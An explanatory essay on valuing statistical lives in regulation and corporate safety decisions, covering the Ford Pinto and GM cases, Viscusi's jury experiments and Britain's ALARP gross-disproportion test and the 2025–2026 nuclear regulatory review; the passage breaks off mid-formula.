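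Hammitt describes a survey that asked 2,000 French residents to choose between treating an older and a younger patient. When both would gain the same number of years, about half would treat the younger one, a third would treat the two equally and a fifth would treat the older one. Among respondents whose answers fitted a consistent principle, only 13% favored whoever would gain more years. The public seems to have some sympathy for the fair innings argument and much less for counting life years.

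Counting life years at a constant value also greatly reduces the value placed on older people's lives. With a VSL of about $12 million at age 40, the value falls to $3.6 million at 75 and $1.9 million at 85. Agencies can reduce the gap by assigning a higher value to each year for older people, who have few left. In 2003 Graham said that recent rules had used $273,000 a year for people over 65 and $172,000 for younger people. But ten years at the higher rate are still worth only $2.7 million, compared with $6.9 million for 40 years at the lower rate.

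Fair innings is also mainly a principle for rationing help, such as scarce medical treatment. Clear Skies was meant to stop power stations from harming people, and an 80-year-old has as strong a claim as anyone not to be killed by someone else's pollution. Counting life years suits measures that extend life only briefly. For other rules, Graham's advice to present results by both methods is reasonable, because officials can then see when the choice of method decides the outcome.

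Age adjustments have since returned in other forms. Kniesner and Viscusi report that the EPA's 2023 estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases value deaths by the years of life lost. They calculate that this method implies a VSL of $24.8 million at birth and $2.8 million at 80. The same year, the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a VSL for children of $23.2 million, double its figure for adults. The commission had already used a doubled value to analyze a rule on window-blind cords. The rule still failed the benefit-cost test, and a court later overturned it.

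### Whether life can have a price

In *Pricing the Priceless*, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) reject the whole method of valuing lives in dollars. They argue that life is not a commodity, since nobody can buy the right to kill someone for $6.3 million, the EPA's figure at the time. Economists usually reply that the value of a statistical life (VSL) puts a price on small risks, not on lives. Heinzerling and Ackerman answer that if a life has infinite value, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it has infinite value too.

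But by this argument, even a one-in-a-million risk of death would be infinitely bad, and nobody could reasonably drive to a restaurant. A Cato Institute review of one of Viscusi's books notes that people buy reasonably safe cars rather than tanks. They treat their lives as irreplaceable but still accept small risks for modest gains.

Heinzerling and Ackerman also argue that agencies discount inconsistently. If the VSL measures the value of lower risk, the benefit arrives as soon as the risk falls, yet agencies discount it from the later date when the death would have occurred. A survey about pesticides in food offers some support, since respondents would pay about as much to avoid a fatal cancer that would develop 10 or 20 years later as one without such a delay. Kniesner and Viscusi doubt that all the answers were consistent. But if the result holds up, agencies should discount delayed deaths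 less, which would raise the value of rules against cancer and wouldn't require abandoning the VSL.

Another objection is that the VSL measures what people would pay as consumers and ignores what they want as citizens. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a wilderness area, although they would have skied there if it had been built. People may likewise want the law to protect strangers more than their own purchases suggest. Adding this concern for others to the VSL is difficult, because someone who cares about a stranger's welfare in general also cares about what the safety measure costs the stranger. Concern for others clearly raises the VSL only when people care more about others' safety than about others' money.

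Supporters of the VSL argue more generally that every safety budget implies a price for a life. An official who funds measures that cost up to $8 million per life saved and rejects one that costs $12 million has valued a life at between those amounts, whether or not anyone writes the number down. Refusing to name a price can also make lives count for less, as it did in OSHA's analysis of chemical labels in 1982 and the EPA's analysis of gas turbines in 2026.

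Regulation can protect people well without putting a price on lives, however. The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets air quality standards, and the 2024 soot standard was among the most protective rules of recent years. In *What should OIRA do?*, Ackerman argues that laws like this one have provided substantial protection at affordable cost. Lives tend to count for less when officials compare costs and benefits in dollars but leave out the deaths. A legislature that doesn't want to price lives can avoid this by requiring a definite level of protection, but it then has to accept that some measures will cost far more per life saved than others.

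### Many small risks and one certain death

If 100,000 people each face an independent 1-in-100,000 risk of death, one of them will die on average. There is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Benefit-cost analysis values removing these risks at one VSL, but few people would accept the same sum as a reason to let a particular person die.

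In a 1968 essay, Thomas Schelling described how people respond differently to identified lives and statistical lives. They will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, he wrote, but hardly react to news that without a new tax, hospitals will get worse and slightly more patients will die.

One view is that it makes no moral difference whether the people who will die can be identified in advance. Patients who die because hospitals are worse will be particular people with families, even if nobody can name them yet. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that regulators have no good reason to focus on a person's risk in the statistical sense, meaning how often people in similar circumstances die. If the deaths themselves are what matters, a death is no less bad because the risk was spread over many people.

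On the opposing view, a policy should be judged by whether it can be justified to each person it affects. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He compares individuals' objections one at a time, without adding them up, so a small gain to each of a million people can't outweigh one person's death. Taken literally, this might forbid driving, which is convenient for most people but certain to kill some.

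Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) defends imposing some risks by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Most people gain more from driving than they lose from the small risk it adds to their lives. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a risk, but saves $150 because the government leaves it alone, also gains by her own judgment. This argument fails for an identified victim, who would die so that other people could each save $150.

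This is the best moral defense of using the VSL, but it has limits. Someone may still die, and it seems odd that a policy could become wrong merely because officials learned the victim's name. The defense also requires that the people at risk share in the savings, which is roughly true of road users but may not be true of people who live downwind of a factory.

For the VSL to apply, the risk to each person must also be small. If ten people each face a 1-in-10 chance of death, the expected number of deaths is still one, but a VSL estimated from small risks is weak evidence of what any of them would accept. An agency could meet this objection by keeping the VSL and also limiting the risk to any one person.

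A limit on individual risk works badly as a substitute for counting expected deaths. When the EPA cleaned up hazardous-waste sites in the 1990s, it focused on the highest risk to any individual, including people who might live near a site in the future. James Hamilton and Viscusi studied 150 of these sites and found that using a benefit-cost test to choose cleanups would have cost less and protected people better. Minorities would have gained most, because many lived in crowded neighborhoods close to the sites.

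## What happened when companies put a price on deaths?

Like regulators, companies that make dangerous products have to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. In the 1970s, analyses at Ford and General Motors (GM) valued each death at $200,000, about a tenth of today's VSL after adjusting for inflation. Juries later awarded very large damages against both companies. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that such verdicts probably discouraged carmakers from analyzing safety at all, and that carmakers should resume these analyses using the VSL.

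### The Hand formula

American negligence law has its own cost test. In 1947 a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbor should have kept an attendant on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner owes a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction.

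When the harm is a death, dividing both sides of B < P × L by P gives B / P < L. B / P is the cost per life saved, so this is the regulators' test with L in place of the VSL. Suppose a stronger part costs $50 per car and lowers the risk of a death by 1 in 100,000 over the car's life, which is $5 million per life saved. The carmaker should fit the part if L is $14.2 million, since P × L is then $142, but need not if L is a court award of $1 million, which makes P × L $10.

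A company's decision also depends on how much it must pay after a death, and compensation for lost earnings is usually far below the VSL. A carmaker that expects to pay $1 million per death saves $40 per car by leaving out the $50 part and paying the claims, even if every jury finds it negligent.

### The Ford Pinto

The Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford launched in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

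By then the Ford Pinto was notorious. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) had accused Ford of delaying inexpensive repairs for eight years because of an internal cost-benefit analysis. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) published the calculation.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
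| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

In 1973, Ford prepared a memo for NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks. The memo covered fires after rollovers in American cars in general, not rear-end crashes in Pintos, and did not consider lawsuits, according to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". That 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the widespread belief that Ford had found it cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn and pay their families.

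The $200,000 came from NHTSA's 1972 estimate of what a road death costs society. Viscusi writes that Ford based the figure on court awards, but the source he cites is a 2003 economics article on how to calculate compensation, which is not evidence of where Ford got its number. That Ford used its regulator's own value matters for judging its motives, but it matters less for the result, because NHTSA's figure, like one based on court awards, was a cost-of-death value and not a VSL.

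By Ford's own estimates, the modification would have cost about $690,000 per life saved, after subtracting the value of the injuries and burned vehicles it would have prevented. A VSL of $5 million to $14 million in 2022 dollars is about $0.8 million to $2.1 million in 1973 dollars. The modification would therefore have passed a test based on the VSL, narrowly at the bottom of this range and easily at the top.

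In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal relied on other evidence about what Ford's managers knew. The court found that Ford's crash tests had punctured the tank at 21 miles per hour, and that the results reached the executives who approved the car. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-test program, testified that they went ahead to save money. Engineers had also written a report on the savings from postponing repairs. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The well-known $11 figure was the price of another modification, for a different kind of crash.

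The Hand formula can be used to estimate roughly whether the $15.30 was worth spending. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires up to mid-1977, and Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in 1978. That is about 1 death per 56,000 cars, so preventing all of them would have been worth $3.60 per car at $200,000 per death, but about $35 at today's VSL converted to 1973 dollars. Some of the victims might have died from the impact anyway, but the count also leaves out survivors with severe burns, like Grimshaw.

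Ford never paid the $125 million. The trial judge offered Grimshaw a choice between $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial, and the appeal court upheld the $3.5 million award. It found that Ford's managers had shown "conscious and callous disregard of public safety in order to maximize corporate profits". Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages* records that the case ended in September 1981, when a further hearing was denied.

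It is less clear whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports figures from Schwartz showing 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. However, another analysis found that the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end fires was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. The Center for Auto Safety's *Attachments B* describes a government test in which a 1976 Pinto lost all its fuel in less than a minute after being hit at about 30 miles per hour. The Pinto seems to have been an ordinary small car with one serious weakness, which Ford knew about and could have fixed cheaply.

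### General Motors' fuel tanks

In 1973 an engineer named Edward Ivey wrote a similar analysis for GM. He also valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing every fuel-fed fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life".

The memo resurfaced after a speeding drunk driver rear-ended a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu and six people suffered severe burns. Their lawyers argued that GM could have eliminated the danger by moving the tank for $8.59 per car, about four times Ivey's $2.20. In 1999 a jury awarded the victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

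Viscusi replaces Ivey's $200,000 with a VSL of $7 million, which raises the benefit to $77 per car. But the $7 million is in 2000 dollars, and Ivey's analysis dates from 1973. Converting today's VSL to 1973 dollars gives a benefit of about $22 per car. At that value, moving the tank would still have been worthwhile if it had prevented at least 40% of the deaths. The jurors objected to the use of numbers, but a more realistic VSL would have supported the safer design.

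### The ignition switch

In the later case of its defective ignition switch, GM estimated the cost of a recall but has never disclosed any estimate of the benefits. The switch, fitted to the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The car then lost power, and its airbags might not inflate in a crash. In 2005 an engineering manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for machinery. By 2007 GM thought a recall would cost about $100 million. It did not report the defect to NHTSA until February 2014, although the law requires companies to report a safety defect within five days of identifying it.

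GM first attributed 13 deaths to the switch, but the count eventually reached 124. At a VSL of $9.2 million, preventing them would have been worth

124 × $9.2 million = $1.141 billion

or about 11 times the estimated cost of the recall. This calculation relies on hindsight, and a recall in 2007 could not have saved people who had already died or whose cars never came in for repair. But it would have been worth $100 million if it had prevented just 11 deaths, even without counting injuries.

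NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law allowed. That was about 3% of $1.141 billion, or about $280,000 per death. GM later paid much more, including $900 million in September 2015 to settle a federal criminal case, but neither the fine nor that settlement was based on the value of the lives lost.

Viscusi suggests that GM neglected safety analysis because juries had punished carmakers for doing it. GM had told employees not to write words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety", and one memo listed "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" among the remarks to avoid. Its chief executive described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but had no intention of doing it. All this is consistent with a fear of lawsuits, but that fear might lead a company to avoid written evidence of any defect even if juries didn't dislike benefit-cost analysis.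 Viscusi acknowledges that nobody has established the cause.

### What mock jurors punished

Viscusi counts ten punitive awards of more than $100 million against American carmakers, and says that the jury heard about a risk analysis in half of them. The verdicts alone don't show whether juries were punishing the companies for the analysis or for the unsafe design. Courts later reduced or overturned many of the awards. A judge cut the Pinto award by 97%, and the $4.8 billion award against GM was reduced to about $1 billion. Appeal courts threw out a $101 million award over GM's pickup trucks and a $250 million award over a Chrysler door latch.

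Experiments can separate the two explanations by changing only the analysis and not the design. Viscusi gave written cases to almost 700 people eligible for jury service. In each case below, a carmaker had decided against a safer electrical system that would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten deaths. A court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the participants decided whether to add punitive damages.

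| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per life, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per life, NHTSA's VSL at the time | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an employee that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

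Participants imposed the largest penalty on the company that placed the highest value on life. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. Participants who thought the company's value was too low had to name a higher sum to show it.

The safer system cost $4 million per life saved, so by NHTSA's standard the company was right to reject it. If each of the ten deaths led to the median award plus $800,000 in compensation, a company that did no analysis would pay $18 million, less than the $40 million cost of the safer system. A company that used NHTSA's VSL would pay $108 million. With awards like these, the company's cheapest option would be to do no analysis and leave the design alone.

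The participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury, and no judge reviewed their awards. The highest value they saw was $3 million, so the experiment does not show how a jury would react to today's VSL. It does suggest that explanation helps, since the median award returned to $1 million when participants were told how earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability.

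### What Viscusi would change

Viscusi's first recommendation is that companies value deaths at the VSL instead of using court awards. If a $50 part cuts a buyer's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and she would pay $142 for that reduction, she is better off if the carmaker fits the part and raises the price by $50. For pedestrians and others who are not part of the sale, the case for using the VSL is instead that the car imposes a risk on them, which is an externality.

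He also wants legal protection for companies that analyze risks responsibly. If a carmaker followed federal procedures, used the Department of Transportation's VSL and found that a safety feature failed the test, an injured person's lawyers could not introduce the analysis in court, though the company could. If the feature passed and the company left it out, the analysis would have no protection. In a stronger version, companies would submit their analyses to the department, and its approval could give them a defense against negligence claims.

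One objection is that the company makes the estimates. A carmaker that wanted to avoid fitting a $50 part could predict too few deaths, and the victims' lawyers could not show the jury the carmaker's analysis. Review by the department would help, but Viscusi himself says NHTSA lacks the resources to monitor products in detail. The protection would also turn the VSL into a legal cutoff, although the department's officials have said it is not one.

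Deciding which documents to protect is also hard. Crash tests and cost estimates go into a risk analysis, but they may also be the best evidence that managers knew of a danger, as they were in the Pinto case. Protecting them could hide wrongdoing, but if they are left unprotected, lawyers can still tell jurors that the company knew, as jurors in the case about GM's pickup trucks said repeatedly. A more modest reform would let both sides use the analysis and have the judge explain why companies do such analyses.

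Viscusi's third proposal concerns penalties. If a company has a probability q of being caught and then pays F for each death, its expected payment per death is q × F. For this to equal the VSL, the payment has to be

F = VSL / q

where F includes any compensation. A company that is certain to be caught should pay the VSL, and one with a 50% chance should pay twice as much. GM concealed its defect for years and settled some claims confidentially. If its chance of being caught was 10%, the formula gives $1.18 billion for the original 13 deaths and $11.4 billion for all 124.

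The formula is weak because jurors have to guess q, the probability, when the company hid the defect, that it would be caught, and they already know that it was. Changing q from 10% to 20% halves the penalty. The formula also fails when a disaster is so large that the company cannot pay.

Viscusi treats the VSL as a possible minimum for such penalties, because people may dislike a new defect more than they value an extra safety feature. In one survey, shoppers would pay $1.04 more for an insecticide that lowered their risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the new version raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Even those willing to buy it wanted about 14 times as much per unit of added risk as shoppers would pay per unit of reduced risk. Viscusi still recommends the ordinary VSL unless researchers can show that such reactions are rational and not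 an exaggerated fear of new risks.

In December 2015 Congress tripled the maximum penalty that NHTSA could impose for a related series of violations, to $105 million. At the VSL of the time, that equaled the value of preventing about 11 deaths. If a company had a 10% chance of being caught, the maximum expected penalty equaled the value of preventing about one death.

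## What happens where the law makes private operators weigh lives against cost?

Ford and General Motors could choose whether to compare the cost of a safer design with the lives it would save, but British law requires companies to make a similar comparison. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety specialists usually call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty matters most for companies whose accidents could kill many people at once, such as the operators of nuclear plants, gas pipelines and offshore oil platforms.

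### Gross disproportion

The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

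The British test is stricter than the American Hand formula because it can require a precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it is expected to prevent. It also puts the burden of proof on the owner. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the act in most workplaces, and its *ALARP "at a glance"* tells inspectors to presume that a company will adopt a safety measure unless the company can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate.

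In symbols, an operator may refuse a measure only if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

The benefit is mainly the number of expected deaths prevented, multiplied by the value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the British government's counterpart to the VSL. The operator must therefore adopt any measure whose cost per life saved is no higher than

disproportion factor × VPF

*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, put the VPF at about £1 million, a figure from the early 2000s. HSE's method raises the VPF with inflation and economic growth per head, which would bring it to roughly £2 million today. At 2025 exchange rates this is about $2.6 million, less than a fifth of the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million.

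The courts have never said how large the disproportion factor should be, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual starting point comes from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high risks to the public. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, still cites these numbers in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued in October 2025.

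HSE gives the example of spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which it calls obviously proportionate. But whether it is proportionate depends on how likely the explosion is. If the chance over the life of the plant is 1 in 1,000, the measure prevents 0.15 expected deaths, a benefit of £300,000 at a VPF of £2 million. The cost is then 3.3 times the benefit, or £6.7 million per life saved.

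| Who bears the risk | Disproportion factor | Highest compulsory cost per life saved | Must the operator spend the £1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, at low risk | 2 | £4 million | No |
| Workers | 3 | £6 million | No |
| The public, at high risk | 10 | £20 million | Yes |

At a factor of 10, the operator would have to spend up to £3 million on this measure. The British threshold is about $5 million per life saved at a factor of 2 and $26 million at a factor of 10. It equals the American threshold of $14.2 million at a factor of about 5.5, so British law is stricter than an American benefit-cost test only for the more serious risks.

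Operators can count lost profits as part of the cost, for example if they have to shut down a power station to install new equipment, but they have to subtract any savings the measure brings, such as less damage to the plant. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, so a company with little money may not expose its neighbours to more risk than a rich one could.

Few decisions involve this arithmetic. Inspectors usually ask whether the operator follows "relevant good practice", meaning controls that regulators already accept as sufficient in similar circumstances. HSE does not let an operator rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to undermine established good practice.

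### A ceiling on risk

A test based on expected deaths can permit very high risks to a few people. If a plant exposed each of ten neighbours to a 1-in-100 chance of death every year, there would be 0.1 expected deaths a year, worth £200,000 at the VPF, or £2 million after applying a factor of 10. If removing the danger cost £5 million a year, the operator could leave it in place under the gross disproportion test alone.

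British regulators prevent this by sorting risks into three bands, a scheme that HSE developed after the Sizewell B inquiry.

- **Unacceptable** risks are too high even for people used to dangerous work, such as miners and deep-sea fishermen. ONR expects an operator to stop work that creates such a risk, unless there is no safer alternative, and does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a justification for continuing.
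- **Tolerable** risks are ones that society will accept in return for the benefits of an activity, provided that the operator has reduced them to ALARP.
- **Broadly acceptable** risks are similar to those of everyday life, such as crossing a road. Regulators do not usually press for further reductions, although the operator's legal duty continues.

The disproportion factor rises with risk across the tolerable band. HSE's withdrawn guidance used a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable band, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable band. Above that boundary, the operator cannot justify the risk by showing that reducing it would cost too much.

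Britain thus limits the risk to any one person and compares costs with expected deaths only below that limit. This answers the objection that a value estimated from small risks may not apply to large ones. American rules on rocket launches also cap the risk to individual members of the public. In Britain, however, an old nuclear site that exceeds one of ONR's limits may sometimes keep running while improvements are made, if nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and there is a clear plan to reduce the risk.

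### From one in a million to 0.02 millisieverts

For a member of the public, HSE treats an annual risk of death of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ONR converts this into a dose of radiation with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose carries some risk and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. The model puts the added risk of a fatal cancer at 5% per sievert. The dose that matches a 1-in-a-million risk is therefore

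0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts

or 0.02 millisieverts a year. ONR uses this as its objective for the dose that anyone outside a nuclear site receives from the site's normal operation.

By the same calculation, a nuclear worker who receives the legal limit of 20 millisieverts in a year faces a risk of 1 in 1,000. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, which corresponds to a risk of 1 in 20,000.

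The objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year is very low compared with other sources of radiation. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Under the linear model, an added dose does the same harm however much radiation a person already receives, so this comparison does not prove that the objective is too strict. Cost is a better argument that it is. Removing a 1-in-a-million risk is worth £2 a year per person at a VPF of £2 million, or £20 with a gross disproportion factor of 10. If 1,000 people living near a plant each received the full 0.02 millisieverts, the test could require the operator to spend at most £20,000 a year to eliminate that dose.

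### The 2025 review

In February 2025 the British government announced a taskforce on nuclear regulation, led by the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because of regulation. It found that operators and regulators concentrated on the words "as low as" in ALARP and neglected "reasonably practicable", so they sometimes kept reducing risks for negligible benefit or at disproportionate cost.

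Two of its examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. The reactor's pool for used fuel was on an upper deck, as is standard for the type. Some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, which has a different design, did not lift fuel more than 30 centimetres. One proposed alternative, a ramp, would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken significant time and money.

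Hitachi-GE also added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation system. According to the review, they were expensive and reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the limit for the public, the filters lowered a person's annual risk of death by about 1 in 200 million, which is worth one penny a year at the VPF. Applying a factor of 10 raises this to only ten pence.

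In a third, contrasting example, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, successfully argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new building. This saved about £94 million and nine months.

The review does not publish the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that companies could speak openly, and it gives no price for the filters or the ramp. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a cost per life saved for any of the cases. But ONR has supported the review's general claim about dose targets. It acknowledged that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly when it lowered some targets in 2006. It lowered them because average doses in the industry had fallen, so earlier improvements became the basis for stricter targets.

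Another complaint was that ALARP leaves out the benefits of nuclear power to society. According to the review, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. ONR believes it has no legal authority to consider decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on" in its decisions. A full benefit-cost analysis would include the harm from burning more gas while a safer reactor is being designed. But a company that could count its project's benefits to society against its neighbours' safety would have an incentive to exaggerate them. The review called for the government to weigh these benefits against safety when it defines tolerable risk, rather than leaving regulators to do so in individual cases.

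### Replacing the test

Fingleton proposed that new legislation replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". What counts as proportionate would depend on the nature, likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of preventing it, official guidance, and whether the safety measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The legal case for this change rests partly on a 2011 UK Supreme Court decision, in which Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding, and ONR still follows *Edwards*. Nail (2025) points out in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that the change could also affect many other industries, because the same act covers health and safety at work generally.

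The proposal doesn't specify a number. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor of 1, the most an operator would have to spend to prevent a death from the most serious tolerable risks would fall from £20 million to £2 million. The spending limit per expected death for people living near a British nuclear plant would then be less than a fifth of the one American regulators use for car passengers. A government that wanted to drop the factor could avoid this by raising the VPF.

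The review also recommended that regulators treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. This would save effort at sites where few people are exposed, but it would work less well for large populations. If a million people each face a 1-in-a-million annual risk, one of them will die each year on average, and a measure that prevented that death for £100,000 a year would be well worth the money. Yet the operator could do nothing, because each person's risk is low enough to be broadly acceptable, unless the regulator decides that the number of people exposed is a compelling reason to act.

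The UK government replied on March 13, 2026, in *Building our nuclear nation*, promising to define gross disproportion in law, consult on the definition by the summer and finish by the end of the year. It was more cautious than Fingleton because it undertook not to reduce protection for workers or the public. It also promised an expert panel to define the three bands of risk for the nuclear industry by June 2026. The panel could not change the legal dose limits, HSE's general framework or the linear no-threshold model. The government called the 0.02 objective overly conservative and said it led to safety upgrades with no health benefits. That is hard to reconcile with keeping the linear no-threshold model, in which every reduction in dose has some benefit, however small.

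Progress has been slow. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) describes an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, which found that by late September the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late and only 10 of the review's 47 recommendations had made significant headway. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026), which covers the regulators' replies to the government that month, mentions neither findings from the expert panel nor a new legal test.

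ONR has meanwhile changed what it can without new legislation. It published a policy stating that relevant good practice is not a legal requirement, and revised its guidance on the safety documents that operators must write. From July to September it consulted on the principles its inspectors use, which include the dose objectives. The final version of the principles is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

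### Is the test to blame?

Defenders of the current system say that inspectors use the dose objectives only to decide when to stop asking for improvements, and that the objectives do not bind operators. Fingleton answers that inspectors and operators both treat them as targets anyway. HSE's guidance already lists as fallacies the ideas that ALARP means continually raising standards, adopting every possible control or eliminating all risk.

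The review's examples also suggest that failing to apply the gross disproportion test did more damage than the test itself. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved its £94 million under the existing law. At a penny per person, the reactor filters would probably fail the test at any factor that regulators have suggested. Fingleton found that most ALARP assessments contain no numerical comparison of costs and benefits, and recommended that operators make such comparisons more often, which would help whether or not the legal test changes.

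Operators have reasons not to argue with the regulator. Many expect adding another safety feature to take less effort than convincing the regulator that they don't need it, and some companies new to Britain fear that objecting would harm their reputation. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial incentive to keep costs down, and consumers and taxpayers pay in the end. Regulators face blame for an accident but get no credit for a power station that opens on time.

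The American carmakers made the opposite mistake and spent too little on safety. Ford and GM competed on price and could sell a car without a regulator first approving its fuel tank, and they left out cheap safety improvements. British nuclear operators need permission before they build and can often pass on the cost, and they have sometimes paid for safety features that save almost nobody. A threshold for private projects would have to counter whichever of these pressures the developer faces. A company racing its competitors is more likely to spend too little, as the carmakers did.

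Another reason to keep some margin in the test is that the operator supplies the estimates and has an incentive to underestimate the risk. HSE's withdrawn guidance warned that the estimated frequency of an accident can be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. A disproportion factor offsets some of the operator's incentive, but a factor of 10 is a crude correction because it penalises honest operators as much as dishonest ones.

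Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex oppose the reforms for broader reasons. In a policy brief excerpted in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the government has assumed the benefits of deregulation without evidence, played down the safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Fingleton's review did take the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. A cost per life saved cannot settle whether to build a nuclear plant, because it only helps to decide how safe the plant should be.

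The British system gives operators of new technologies less guidance, because there may be no good practice to copy. HSE then expects the operator to start from first principles and compare the risk with the cost of reducing it, using a formal cost-benefit analysis if the potential consequences are serious. But new technologies also have the least evidence about how likely an accident is. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to take a precautionary approach when there was good reason to think serious harm might occur and the science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a safety measure with confidence. In that situation, an operator could not refuse the measure simply because its own best estimate put the cost per life saved above the threshold.

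## What would the threshold demand of a private project that could kill millions?

US agencies already apply the value of a statistical life (VSL) to private companies. When NHTSA requires better brakes, for example, carmakers and their customers pay for them. But agencies do this one rule at a time, and a new technology may have no rules yet. If its developer could cause an accident that killed thousands or millions of outsiders, the simplest proposal is to hold the developer to the threshold a regulator would use. The developer would then have to buy every safety measure that costs less than $14.2 million per expected death prevented.

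### The case for one threshold

Someone killed by a leak from a private laboratory loses as much as someone killed by the collapse of a public bridge, and the formula for the VSL does not depend on who owns the project. The Department of Transportation uses the same figure for the government's own investments and when it "controls external market impacts by regulation".

Private ownership changes who benefits. People who live near a public bridge can usually cross it, while people endangered by a private project may get nothing from it. This difference doesn't justify requiring less safety spending from a private developer, and it may justify requiring more.

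A developer left to itself will spend too little, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, and that spending x billion dollars on safety lowers this chance to 0.001 × e^(−x). At $14.2 million per life, the accident would do $14.2 trillion of harm. Spending should rise until the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which happens when

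x = ln(0.001 × H)

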